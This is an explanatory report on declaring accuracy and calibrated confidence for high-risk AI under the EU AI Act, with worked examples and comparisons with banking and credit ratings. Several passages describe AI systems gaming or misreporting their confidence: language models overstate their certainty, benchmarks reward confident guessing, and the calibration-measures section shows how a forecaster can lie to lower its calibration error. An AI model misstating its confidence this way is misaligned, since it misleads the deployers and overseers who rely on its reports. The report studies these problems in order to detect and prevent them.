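A declared accuracy level describes a system's answers as a whole. A calibrated confidence describes how likely each answer is to be right. Suppose a hiring tool predicts whether each of 1,000 applicants can do a job, and it is right about 900 of them. The provider could sell three versions that give identical answers but attach different confidence to them:

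| Version | Stated confidence | Errors implied | Actual errors | Errors among the 500 least certain answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for every answer | 100 | 100 | About 50 |
| B | 99% for every answer | 10 | 100 | About 50 |
| C | 99% for 500 answers, 81% for the other 500 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

The provider would declare 90% accuracy for all three versions. But a recruiter with time to recheck half the answers would find 95 of the 100 errors with version C and only about 50 with the others, where every answer looks equally certain and the recruiter has to guess which to recheck. Version B is the most dangerous because it reports a 1% chance of error for each answer when the real chance is 10%.

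Declaring only overall accuracy is rather like publishing one default rate for all of an agency's grades together.

Articles 13 and 15 and Annex IV do not require calibration or a confidence for single outputs. The best argument that they do so indirectly rests on two other duties. Where applicable, the instructions must help deployers interpret the system's output, and under Article 14 the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret it correctly. If a tool displays "99%" beside an applicant's name, nobody can interpret that number without knowing how often answers marked 99% are right. This argument is fair for tools that display a probability but much weaker for tools that give only a yes or no, because nothing in those articles obliges a provider to add a probability.

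Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, argues that telling users how uncertain a system is about a specific output may sometimes reduce risk more effectively than explaining the output. The most accurate models are often the hardest to explain, and the usual techniques for explaining their outputs can be unreliable. He offers uncertainty reporting as an option for regulators and standard-setters to consider, and doesn't claim that the Act requires it.

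### Spain's guideline

Spain's AI supervisor comes closer to asking for confidence reporting. In a guideline on accuracy, AESIA (2025) notes that a model's outputs may not come with a level of certainty if nobody has calibrated the model or allowed for its uncertainty. AESIA says that a system "can" show a percentage of certainty with each result, but that the model's uncertainty "must" be documented. The guideline has no legal force, so even the documentation is not legally required. AESIA plans to update the guideline to reflect the Omnibus.

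Its main worked example also shows how easily a provider could follow the advice and leave calibration out. In the example, an invented system sorts complaints into true and false "with a degree of probability". One of the accuracy metrics the provider picks is the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Like the Gini ratio for credit ratings, this metric measures only discrimination, so it would not change if the system halved every probability it gave. The provider could declare a score of 0.95 even if only 40% of the complaints marked 80% likely to be false were false.

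AESIA identifies the risk that the authorities will mishandle a person's true complaint because the system marked it as false. Whoever reads the system's score has to decide how much weight to give an "80%".

### The missing accuracy standard

A technical standard will probably determine what most providers declare. Once the EU publishes a reference to a "harmonised" standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to write standards in ten areas, including accuracy. The accuracy standard must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their accuracy metrics and levels.

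The Commission defines accuracy broadly, as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. It warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which it treats as only one of several metrics. A provider of a tool that outputs probabilities could therefore reasonably declare a calibration measure as one of its accuracy metrics. But the section on accuracy doesn't mention calibration, so the provider could also leave it out.

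The draft standard on accuracy has changed number, so the current prEN 18229-2 is the wrong place to look for a rule on accuracy or calibration. When AESIA cited prEN 18229-2 in December 2025, the draft was titled "Accuracy and Robustness". The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) still used that title in February, when the working group's final version was about to go to the Commission. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency" and no longer showed a part on accuracy. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, lists a separate project for "Part 4: Accuracy" that began on 4 August 2026.

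The new draft's public summary, on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, lists "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" and describes the document as not specific to any sector. A standard that has to suit hiring tools, exam marking and credit scoring is unlikely to set one metric or a minimum score for each. The summary doesn't mention calibration or confidence. The full text might, but the public can't check because, according to ETUC, all standards projects under way are subject to confidentiality requirements. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, asked the Commission for more openness in how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

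The work is also late. The Commission's request, dated June 2025, set a deadline of 31 August that year. CEN and CENELEC aimed instead for the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025), and in October 2026 they announced a "final stretch" before publication. A related draft on quality management failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, yet it was on Luxembourg's list of published standards by July. So the accuracy part could still be ready well before December 2027. Part of the difficulty comes from the technology. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that AI systems are harder to standardize than most products because they can behave randomly and depend heavily on their data.

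### Who picks the metric and the test cases

Until a standard narrows the choice, the provider picks the metric, according to AESIA, which adds that the metric should fit the system's purpose and risks. A bad choice can hide the fact that a system is useless. If only 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable for a job, a tool that rejects everyone is 95% accurate. AESIA recommends that providers include trivial baselines like this one when they compare a system with alternatives. A deployer who saw the comparison would know that 95% accuracy doesn't show that a tool is useful.

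The provider normally picks the test cases too. Suppose a tool is right about 95% of applicants with conventional careers and 80% of those with unusual ones. If 90% of the test cases have conventional careers, the provider can honestly report 93.5% accuracy. That figure is no use to an employer whose applicants are evenly split between the two groups, because the tool would be right about only 87.5% of them.

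This freedom is wider than the one the SEC left to rating agencies in 2007, because an AI provider can report on cases it has assembled itself. A rating agency could choose its formula and its definition of default, but it was reporting on ratings it had already issued to real borrowers and couldn't replace the borrowers that defaulted with safer ones.

Article 10 of the Act requires test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and to take account of the setting in which deployers will use it. Annex IV requires the provider's technical file to describe the data, so a regulator who asked for the file could spot a test set made up of easy cases. But providers of most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance, and nobody outside the company has to check the file before the system goes on sale.

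In one respect, though, the AI Act is much stricter than the US law of 2006, under which a rating agency could not be punished for a bad default record. An AI provider whose system is not accurate enough breaches Article 15 even if it declares the poor figure honestly, and fines for breaching a provider's duties run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The penalty makes the declared figure matter more, but it also gives providers a reason to choose a flattering metric, particularly as the Act does not define an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

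Schnurr proposes that an AI system should be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task, or as any better non-AI system in common use. A provider whose system fell short could still sell it, but only by proving that the benefits to society outweighed the risks. This principle is sensible where people and machines can answer the same questions and someone later learns the right answers, as with reading X-rays. It is hard to apply in hiring, because an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. Schnurr's paper came from a think tank project to which Amazon and Microsoft, among others, gave support or input, though he says the views are his own.

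Article 15(2) offers a more promising remedy because it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and common measurement methods. With a shared test set for each use, providers would no longer choose the metric or the test cases. But the Commission only has to encourage such benchmarks "as appropriate", and Article 15 does not require providers to use them.

### Rules that come closer

US rules on health software require more information about testing. Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required developers of certified health-record software to show users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply. These include the validity and fairness of the tool's predictions, reported separately for test data from the same source as the training data and for data from elsewhere. If a developer has no results from outside data, the software must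 indicate that the information is not available. A hospital could therefore learn whether a tool had worked anywhere other than where its developer built it, which it might not learn from a single declared accuracy level.

Many of these tools give a probability, such as a 20% risk of sepsis, so calibration would be natural to report. But the rule lets developers choose how to measure validity, so they can report discrimination alone. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping these requirements as part of a wider effort to cut regulation.

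In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI in medical devices. It recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals and for different groups of patients. If a device detects 90% of tumours with an interval of 86% to 94%, the interval describes how precisely the test measured the 90%. It is not a confidence report, because a doctor can't use it to judge how far to trust the device about a particular patient. The draft is only a recommendation, and companies may use other methods.

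The closest match among existing rules comes from banking. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank may use its own models to estimate how likely its borrowers are to default, and those estimates help to set its capital. The bank must regularly compare the estimated probability for each grade with the default rate that followed, and analyse the reasons when the two are too far apart. Banks also publish a comparison of this kind every year. Rating agencies do not have to publish a true calibration test like this one.

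The contrast with the AI Act is odd because Annex III also covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. A bank could face a calibration test on the model used to set its capital but only a loose accuracy declaration on the one used to decide who gets a loan. Banking supervisors can demand more because they have a clear outcome to check, a date by which to check it, and staff to check it, all of which hiring currently lacks.

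### A disclosure duty with a record

The EU rules haven't been tested, but since July 2023 New York City has required employers to publish figures about AI hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

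The audit covers selection by sex, race and ethnicity, and its main figure is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. This ratio does not measure accuracy, since a tool that picked candidates at random would score close to a perfect 1. The law still provides useful evidence of whether companies publish what they are told to.

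For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These numbers do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because some may use no such tool. Others may have decided that theirs falls outside the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and an employer can say that its recruiters make the decisions. Wright and colleagues call this state "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law. *Auditing Work* (Lara Groves and colleagues, 2024), based on 16 interviews with auditors and other practitioners, similarly concluded that the law had not clearly defined which tools it covered or who counted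 as an independent auditor, so the companies involved largely settled those questions themselves.

Enforcement didn't fill the gap. The city agency responsible relied mainly on complaints, and it had received only two, according to a New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right agency. Few candidates would know to complain, since someone who never received a notice has little reason to suspect that a tool screened them.

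The SEC kept a register of rating agencies, so it knew which ones owed it an Exhibit 1. The EU database could serve the same purpose. The AI Act also makes it harder than in New York to avoid the rules by saying that a person made the final decision. A provider can argue that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people, as most tools that score applicants do. Providers must also declare accuracy in the instructions, which customers need to use the system. Missing figures should therefore be less common than in New York, although a regulator would still have to read the instructions to judge whether the stated accuracy level is meaningful.

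## How AI confidence is measured, and how the figure can mislead

Developers produce confidence figures in three quite different ways, so a regulator who finds "90% confidence" in a provider's instructions first has to ask which one the developer used.

Many systems calculate a probability for each possible answer. A model that reads scans might give 0.9 to "malignant" and 0.1 to "benign", and the developer reports the 0.9 as the model's confidence. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, calculates a probability for each word or part of a word it could write next. These probabilities require no extra computation, but companies often don't let customers see them. In a language model they also depend on wording, since the same answer can be phrased in many ways.

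The developer can instead ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model, which is why ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) used stated confidence in *ConfidenceBench* to compare 15 models from three companies. They warn that the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. Stated figures also tend to cluster. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), most fell on two or three values, such as 95 and 100.

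The third way is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If nine out of ten match, the confidence is 90%. This takes several times as much computing, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will get a confidence of 100%.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure for checking any of these figures on a test set is expected calibration error, or ECE. The developer sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right:

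ECE = sum over all bins of (*n* ÷ *N*) × |average confidence − share right|

Here *n* is the number of answers in the bin and *N* is the total, so larger bins count for more. Perfect calibration gives zero.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

In this formula, *p* is the stated confidence, and *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81.

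Suppose a system assigns 90% confidence to its answer in each of 10,000 cases. It is right on 98% of one half, perhaps applicants with conventional careers, and on 82% of the other half. Two rival systems give the same answers but with different confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | ECE, all cases | Gap in the easier half | Gap in the harder half | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every case | 0 | 8 points too low | 8 points too high | 0.0900 |
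| 98% on the easier half, 82% on the harder | 0 | None | None | 0.0836 |
| 99% on every case | 0.09 | 1 point too high | 17 points too high | 0.0981 |

The first system has a calibration error of zero because it is right 9,000 times out of 10,000, which matches its stated confidence. But an employer whose applicants all come from the harder half would see nearly twice as many errors as that confidence implies.

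The Brier score does distinguish the first two systems. The first scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.0900. The second scores 0.0196 on the easier half and 0.1476 on the harder half, for an average of 0.0836. The difference, 0.0064, is the square of the 0.08 gap that pooling the two halves hid.

The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a part that depends on how well the stated figures separate right answers from wrong ones. The third system scores worse than the first only because of calibration, and the second scores better only because of separation. A reader therefore can't tell from a single Brier score whether calibration or separation is at fault. The score also depends on how hard the cases are. Someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25, which is the best anyone can expect.

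### Ways to flatter the figure

A provider has at least six ways to make its AI look better calibrated than a deployer will find it to be. Some closely resemble past practices in credit rating.

| Practice | Documented counterpart in credit ratings |
|---|---|
| Pooling unlike cases | Yes. The SEC's class for asset-backed securities mixed mortgages, car loans and credit card debt. |
| Choosing the bins | None. Agencies set their grades before anyone knows which debts will default. |
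| Using easy test cases | Partial. Most data on subprime loans came from years of rising house prices, but the agencies did not choose those years. |
| Tuning on the test data | None. A default table uses the grades that debts held at the start. |
| Dropping abstentions | Yes. Agencies withdrew ratings, and at least one did not track later defaults. |
| Using an old version's record | Yes. Moody's relaxed its Aaa limit for CDOs in 2004 without telling investors, so the earlier record described a stricter grade. |

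The pooling in the worked example can easily happen by accident. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested two language models in several languages and found much worse calibration outside English, with a calibration error of about 23% for one model and 27–28% for the other. A provider that tested mainly in English would report a far better figure. Reporting separate figures for different groups helps, but only with the groups that someone thought to check. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) therefore looks for regions of poor calibration without fixing the groups in advance.

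The choice of bins matters because errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose a system states 85% confidence on 500 answers and is right on 95% of them, then states 95% on another 500 and is right on only 85%. Its confidence is misleading, since it is wrong more often on the answers it is surer of. Yet the calibration error is zero if bins are 20 points wide, because all 1,000 answers fall into one bin, and 0.10 if bins are 10 points wide.

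In practice, changing the number of bins usually makes a smaller difference. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the calibration error rose from 0.133 with five bins to 0.156 with twenty, and the three versions of the model tested ranked in the same order. *Rescaling confidence* found that GPT-5.2's error on one test shifted by up to about 13% of its value between ten bins and twenty. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found a larger difference for an image classifier, whose error measured about 0.02 with 15 bins but proved to be at least twice that with finer bins. So a provider could perhaps halve its reported error by choosing bins, but could rarely make a badly calibrated system look good.

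A provider can report a much lower calibration error by using easier test cases, without changing the system or the formula. A system that gives 97% confidence for every answer has a calibration error of one point on a test where it is right 96% of the time, and 27 points on a test where it is right 70% of the time. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence gives a deceptively low error wherever accuracy is high.

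Tuning is harder to judge because some of it is legitimate. If answers given 99% confidence are right 90% of the time, the developer can replace the 99% with 90%. This recalibration is good practice if the developer then tests the result on fresh cases. Recalibrating on the test cases can bring the measured calibration error close to zero for almost any system.

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.071 to 0.081 for models tested on loans from a different period. Recalibrating the models with the outcomes of those same loans cut the errors to between 0.005 and 0.029. The study did this to diagnose the problem and states that a lender could not use the correction, because it would not yet know the outcomes. A provider that published only the lower figures would be reporting calibration that was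 possible only in hindsight.

A model's confidence may be accurate on one dataset but not on another. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a kidney disease model had a calibration error of 0.000 after recalibration, but about 0.75 on a second group of patients. The test was severe because the share of patients with the disease differed by 39 percentage points between the groups, and the researchers had to fill in seven measurements with values from the first dataset.

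Abstentions, where a system declines to answer, raise the same problem as withdrawn ratings. Suppose a system would state 95% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and be right on 95% of the 800 easier ones and 40% of the 200 harder ones. If it answers everything, it is right 84% of the time and its calibration error is 11 points. If it declines the harder questions and the provider leaves them out of the calculation, the error is zero. Declining helps when a person can take over those cases, but the deployer needs to know there will be 200 of them. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal on their four-option questions as a random guess with 25% confidence. They argue that leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most often on difficult questions look better than they are.

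A new version of a system may also be worse calibrated than the old one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in *ConfidenceBench*, had the worst Brier score (0.367) of all 15 models, including those from Google's previous generation. Even one stage of training can change calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by OpenAI researchers, reports that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards preferred answers, but less so afterwards.

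An old record can mislead even if the system never changes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but their calibration worsened as the injury's frequency and its links to the predictors changed. A hospital that monitored only discrimination, which measures how well a model ranks patients, would have missed the decline in calibration.

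### Calibration without knowledge

Even a provider that avoided all six practices could report excellent calibration for a system whose confidence figures carry almost no information about individual cases. The system could give its average success rate as its confidence every time, like a rating agency that gives every debt the same grade. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that roughly this method gives any classifier a calibration error of zero without changing its accuracy.

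That trick requires knowing the average. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated over time without knowing anything about the weather or assuming that it follows any pattern. The forecaster only has to see each day's outcome before making the next forecast, and choose some forecasts at random.

The randomness is essential. Without it, an opponent who knew the forecaster's rule and controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be off by at least 50 percentage points. Randomness prevents this by keeping the opponent from predicting the forecast.

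Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of the field, prove the result by treating forecasting as a game between the forecaster and nature:

1. The forecaster may use only evenly spaced probabilities, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.
2. Suppose nature had to reveal its plan first, including any randomness in it. The forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day and state the nearest permitted value. The only errors would come from rounding and luck, and luck averages out over many days.
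3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every plan. By the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, the forecaster must also have a single randomized strategy that does equally well without knowing nature's plan.

The forecaster can make the rounding error as small as they like by using finer spacing. The strategy uses no meteorology, so passing a calibration test is not evidence that a forecaster knows any. Foster and Vohra use a run of alternating dry and wet days to show how little calibration can mean. The scores here are calculated from their forecasts.

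| Forecast on dry days | Forecast on wet days | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the third forecaster to the first, though only the first is calibrated.

More demanding tests do not solve the problem in principle. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts and reliably pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster can also pass any such test with the right strategy. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can prepare for a mixture of possible tests.

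Regulators should worry less about this strategy than about the easy trick of stating the average, which requires no game theory. The strategy may be extremely hard to compute. Lance Fortnow and Vohra built a simple test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which no known method does efficiently on ordinary computers. The strategy also depends on prompt feedback, which a hiring tool rarely gets.

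### Which measures reward honesty

Another defect of calibration error is that a forecaster can sometimes lower it by lying. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) examined the common calibration measures and found this problem in all of them.

In their example, events come in groups of three: first a fair coin flip, then an event that never happens, then one that always happens. An honest forecaster who knows this states 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 groups the coin will rarely land heads exactly 50 times, so the forecaster has a small calibration error, about 0.013 on average.

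A dishonest forecaster can reduce the calibration error to zero. If the coin lands heads, the forecaster states 50% for the second event, which it knows won't happen. If the coin lands tails, it states 50% for the third event, which it knows will happen. Exactly half of the events given 50% then happen. But the forecaster has hidden what it knew about 100 events, so its Brier score worsens from 0.083 to 0.167.

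Haghtalab and colleagues' remedy is to calculate the error on a random selection of the forecasts. The forecaster then can't tell which past errors will count, so has little reason to try to cancel them out. Under this measure, the error from honest forecasting is at most a constant factor larger than the error from the best possible strategy. However, Qiao and Zhao (2025) showed in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* that the measure can't also guarantee that people will lose little by acting on forecasts that score well.

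Most AI test results are simpler, because the system gives all its answers before anyone scores them, but a system can still lower its ordinary calibration error by misstating its confidence. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true chances of events are spread between one-third and two-thirds. An honest forecaster states a different number for each event. Unless similar forecasts are grouped into wider bins, each one is compared with a single outcome, and the calibration error is at least one-third. A forecaster who states 50% every time gets an error close to zero.

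They propose a measure that removes this incentive completely. It picks a random cut-off *q* between 0 and 1, splits the forecasts into those below *q* and those at or above it, and adds up the errors (stated probability minus outcome) on each side:

Averaged two-bin error = average over *q* of [(sum of errors below *q*)² + (sum of errors from *q* up)²] ÷ *N*²

Forecasters can't expect to do better on this measure by lying. Its expected value has two parts. The first depends only on how unpredictable the events are, so no forecast can change it. The second can't be negative, and it is already zero for an honest forecaster.

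But a truthful calibration measure still barely rewards informativeness. In the worked example with 10,000 cases, the system that states 90% throughout has the same expected score as the one that states 98% and 82%, while the system that states 99% scores nearly a thousand times worse. The new measure would therefore detect exaggeration but would not help a deployer choose between the other two systems.

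A proper scoring rule is one whose expected score is best when forecasters state what they really believe. The Brier score, where lower is better, is an example. Someone who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.25 if they say 90%. The expected penalty for exaggerating is always the square of the exaggeration. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, use this property to repair calibration measures for forecasts made one after another. They prove that no reasonable measure can be perfectly truthful in that setting, but that subtracting an allowance for luck and adding a small Brier term makes a measure extremely close to truthful.

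A score from a proper scoring rule is hard to interpret on its own. A Brier score of 0.09 would be excellent for predicting which start-ups will survive but terrible for reading postcodes. Foster and Vohra point out more generally that these rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one alone, because nobody knows the best possible score.

Comparing forecasters also avoids much of the difficulty with ignorant ones. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes checking whether each forecaster is still calibrated when the cases are sorted by what the others forecast. In the worked example, this would expose the system that states 90% throughout, because it is 8 points too low on the cases where its rival states 98% and 8 points too high on the rest. The tester would not need to know in advance that careers were what divided the cases. *Comparative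 Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) similarly shows that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed.

These results assume that at least one forecaster knows the true probabilities, which is a demanding assumption for a hiring tool. If none does, several ignorant forecasters may all pass. Feinberg and Stewart describe a variant that prevents this, but it also fails some forecasters who know the true probabilities. In practice, a deployer needs a rival forecaster good enough to reveal the differences that matter.

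### How well calibrated current models are

Recent tests mostly concern language models, and most find overconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had AI agents judge whether attempts at 100 difficult programming tasks had succeeded. *Last Step Matters* (2026) recorded agents' confidence halfway through long tasks. The hardest test was in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, where Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry.

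| Task | Source | Average confidence | Right or successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six question sets | Michael and colleagues | 88% | 79% |
| Programming, GPT | *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* | 73% | 35% |
| Programming, Gemini | *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* | 77% | 22% |
| Programming, Claude | *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* | 61% | 27% |
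| Long tasks, halfway | *Last Step Matters* | 77% | 31% |
| 87 open conjectures | Khaitan and colleagues | 62% | 10% |

Overconfidence grows as tasks get harder. Michael and colleagues found that most models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions but overconfident on logic puzzles and when spotting false answers. They also asked models to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was right within a given number of years, then checked that chance against official life tables. For the narrowest range, the models stated an average chance of 34.2%, when the true chance was 9.6%. People show the same pattern. A likely explanation is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so it falls too little when accuracy drops.

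Models that reason at length before answering were better calibrated on the age questions, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others. Miscalibration can therefore be reduced, though more reasoning doesn't remove it on very hard tasks.

The conjectures are an extreme case, partly because Khaitan and colleagues had the model pick the problems itself and keep only those it gave at least a 50% chance of solving. This favours problems where it had overestimated its ability. It still solved nine of them, with computer-checked proofs. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. But its ranking was useful, since it solved 23.5% of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, and 7.1% of the rest. A mathematician could use the model's confidence figures to decide which problem to try first, but not whether trying was worthwhile.

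Results for a single model can vary just as much. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Claude was slightly underconfident on every type of question. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, Claude had a calibration error of 46% and Gemini 50%, according to Scale AI figures from February 2026 in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Claude answered 34% of the questions correctly, so nearly all of its error must be overconfidence.

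Some of the gap may come from the exam itself. The research group FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the exam's official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the true answer to such a question will be marked wrong and look overconfident. Scale AI's calibration measure also gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. But neither point is likely to explain a difference this large, so a provider could honestly describe the same model as well or badly calibrated depending on the test it chose.

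Kalai and colleagues offer a reason why models guess so confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains by guessing. Over 1,000 such questions, it would score about 100 points and make about 900 false statements, while a model that always answered "I don't know" would score zero. Developers who compete on these benchmarks therefore have a reason to train models that guess.

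They propose telling the model how sure it should be before answering, and setting the penalty for errors to match:

Penalty for a wrong answer = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the required confidence. A right answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If *t* is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. At 80% confidence, a model would lose one point on average by answering, so it should decline. At 95%, it would gain half a point on average.

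This is a convincing account of why models guess, but it doesn't fully explain why they overstate their confidence. A model could guess and still report only 10% confidence, which accuracy-only scoring would neither penalize nor reward. Humanity's Last Exam collects confidence figures, but Scale Labs ranks models on its leaderboard by accuracy and reports calibration error separately.

Training can reduce the guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. To set the reward, the developer has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms in general benchmarks, because the harms depend on the use. It is easier for a system sold for one purpose, such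 as screening job applicants.

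## Designing a confidence report for high-risk AI

A confidence report is easiest to design for a system that does one job and whose mistakes eventually become known. Credit scoring, a high-risk use under the AI Act, is a good example. Suppose a lender uses an AI system to estimate each applicant's chance of defaulting within a year. In this example, which uses invented figures, the system handles 20,000 applications in six months. It approves 12,000, declines 6,000 and refers 2,000 to the lender's staff, who approve 1,200 of them. Once every loan is a year old, the lender counts the defaults.

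| Decision | Applications | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the system | 12,000 | 12,000 | 480 (4.0%) | 600 | 5.0% (4.6–5.4%) |
| Referred to staff | 2,000 | 1,200 | 96 (8.0%) | 108 | 9.0% (7.5–10.8%) |
| Declined by the system | 6,000 | 0 | 1,200 if approved (20.0%) | Unknown | Unknown |

If the provider reported only that 95% of the loans its system approved did not default, the statement would be true, but readers would not learn that defaults were 25% higher than predicted or which borrowers defaulted. The next table divides the 12,000 approved loans by the risk the system stated and by the borrower's type of work.

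| Approved loans | Number | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated risk 1% | 4,000 | 40 | 44 | 1.1% (0.8–1.5%) |
| Stated risk 3% | 4,000 | 120 | 136 | 3.4% (2.9–4.0%) |
| Stated risk 8% | 4,000 | 320 | 420 | 10.5% (9.6–11.5%) |
| Employees | 10,000 | 380 | 400 | 4.0% (3.6–4.4%) |
| Self-employed | 2,000 | 100 | 200 | 10.0% (8.8–11.4%) |

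The system was nearly right about employees, but self-employed borrowers defaulted twice as often as it predicted.

### Rules drawn from the credit record

A regulator should fix the formula and the definition of an error before anyone knows the results, because one group of companies rated by Moody's had a default rate of 23%, 42% or 61% depending on the formula. In the loan example, a default is a payment more than 90 days late within a year of the loan. This rule is harder to apply to AI because loans, exam marks and job applications each need their own definition of an error. In exam marking, the nearest thing to a right answer may be the mark a second examiner would give, in which case the report should call its figure "agreement with examiners" rather than "accuracy".

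Every percentage needs an interval and the number of cases behind it, which four rating agencies left out of the statistics that GAO audited. AI systems often produce large samples, but these can be less conclusive than they look. The interval of 4.6% to 5.4%, which excludes the predicted 4.0%, assumes that borrowers default independently. If the correlation between defaults is just 0.001, the 12,000 loans carry as much information as about 920 independent ones. The interval then widens to 3.6% to 6.4%, and a bad year for the economy could explain the whole gap between the predicted and actual default rates. A single software fault can likewise affect thousands of cases at once. Showing figures for several half-years side by side would help readers tell a faulty system from a recession.

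The report should include cases that the system refers to staff or that staff overrule. Leaving them out could improve the figures, just as rating agencies could improve theirs by withdrawing ratings. Suppose the system had referred to staff half of the loans with a predicted default rate of 8%. Its remaining approvals would have a predicted rate of 3.2% and an actual rate of 3.9%. The gap would shrink from 1.0 to 0.7 percentage points, although none of the predictions had improved.

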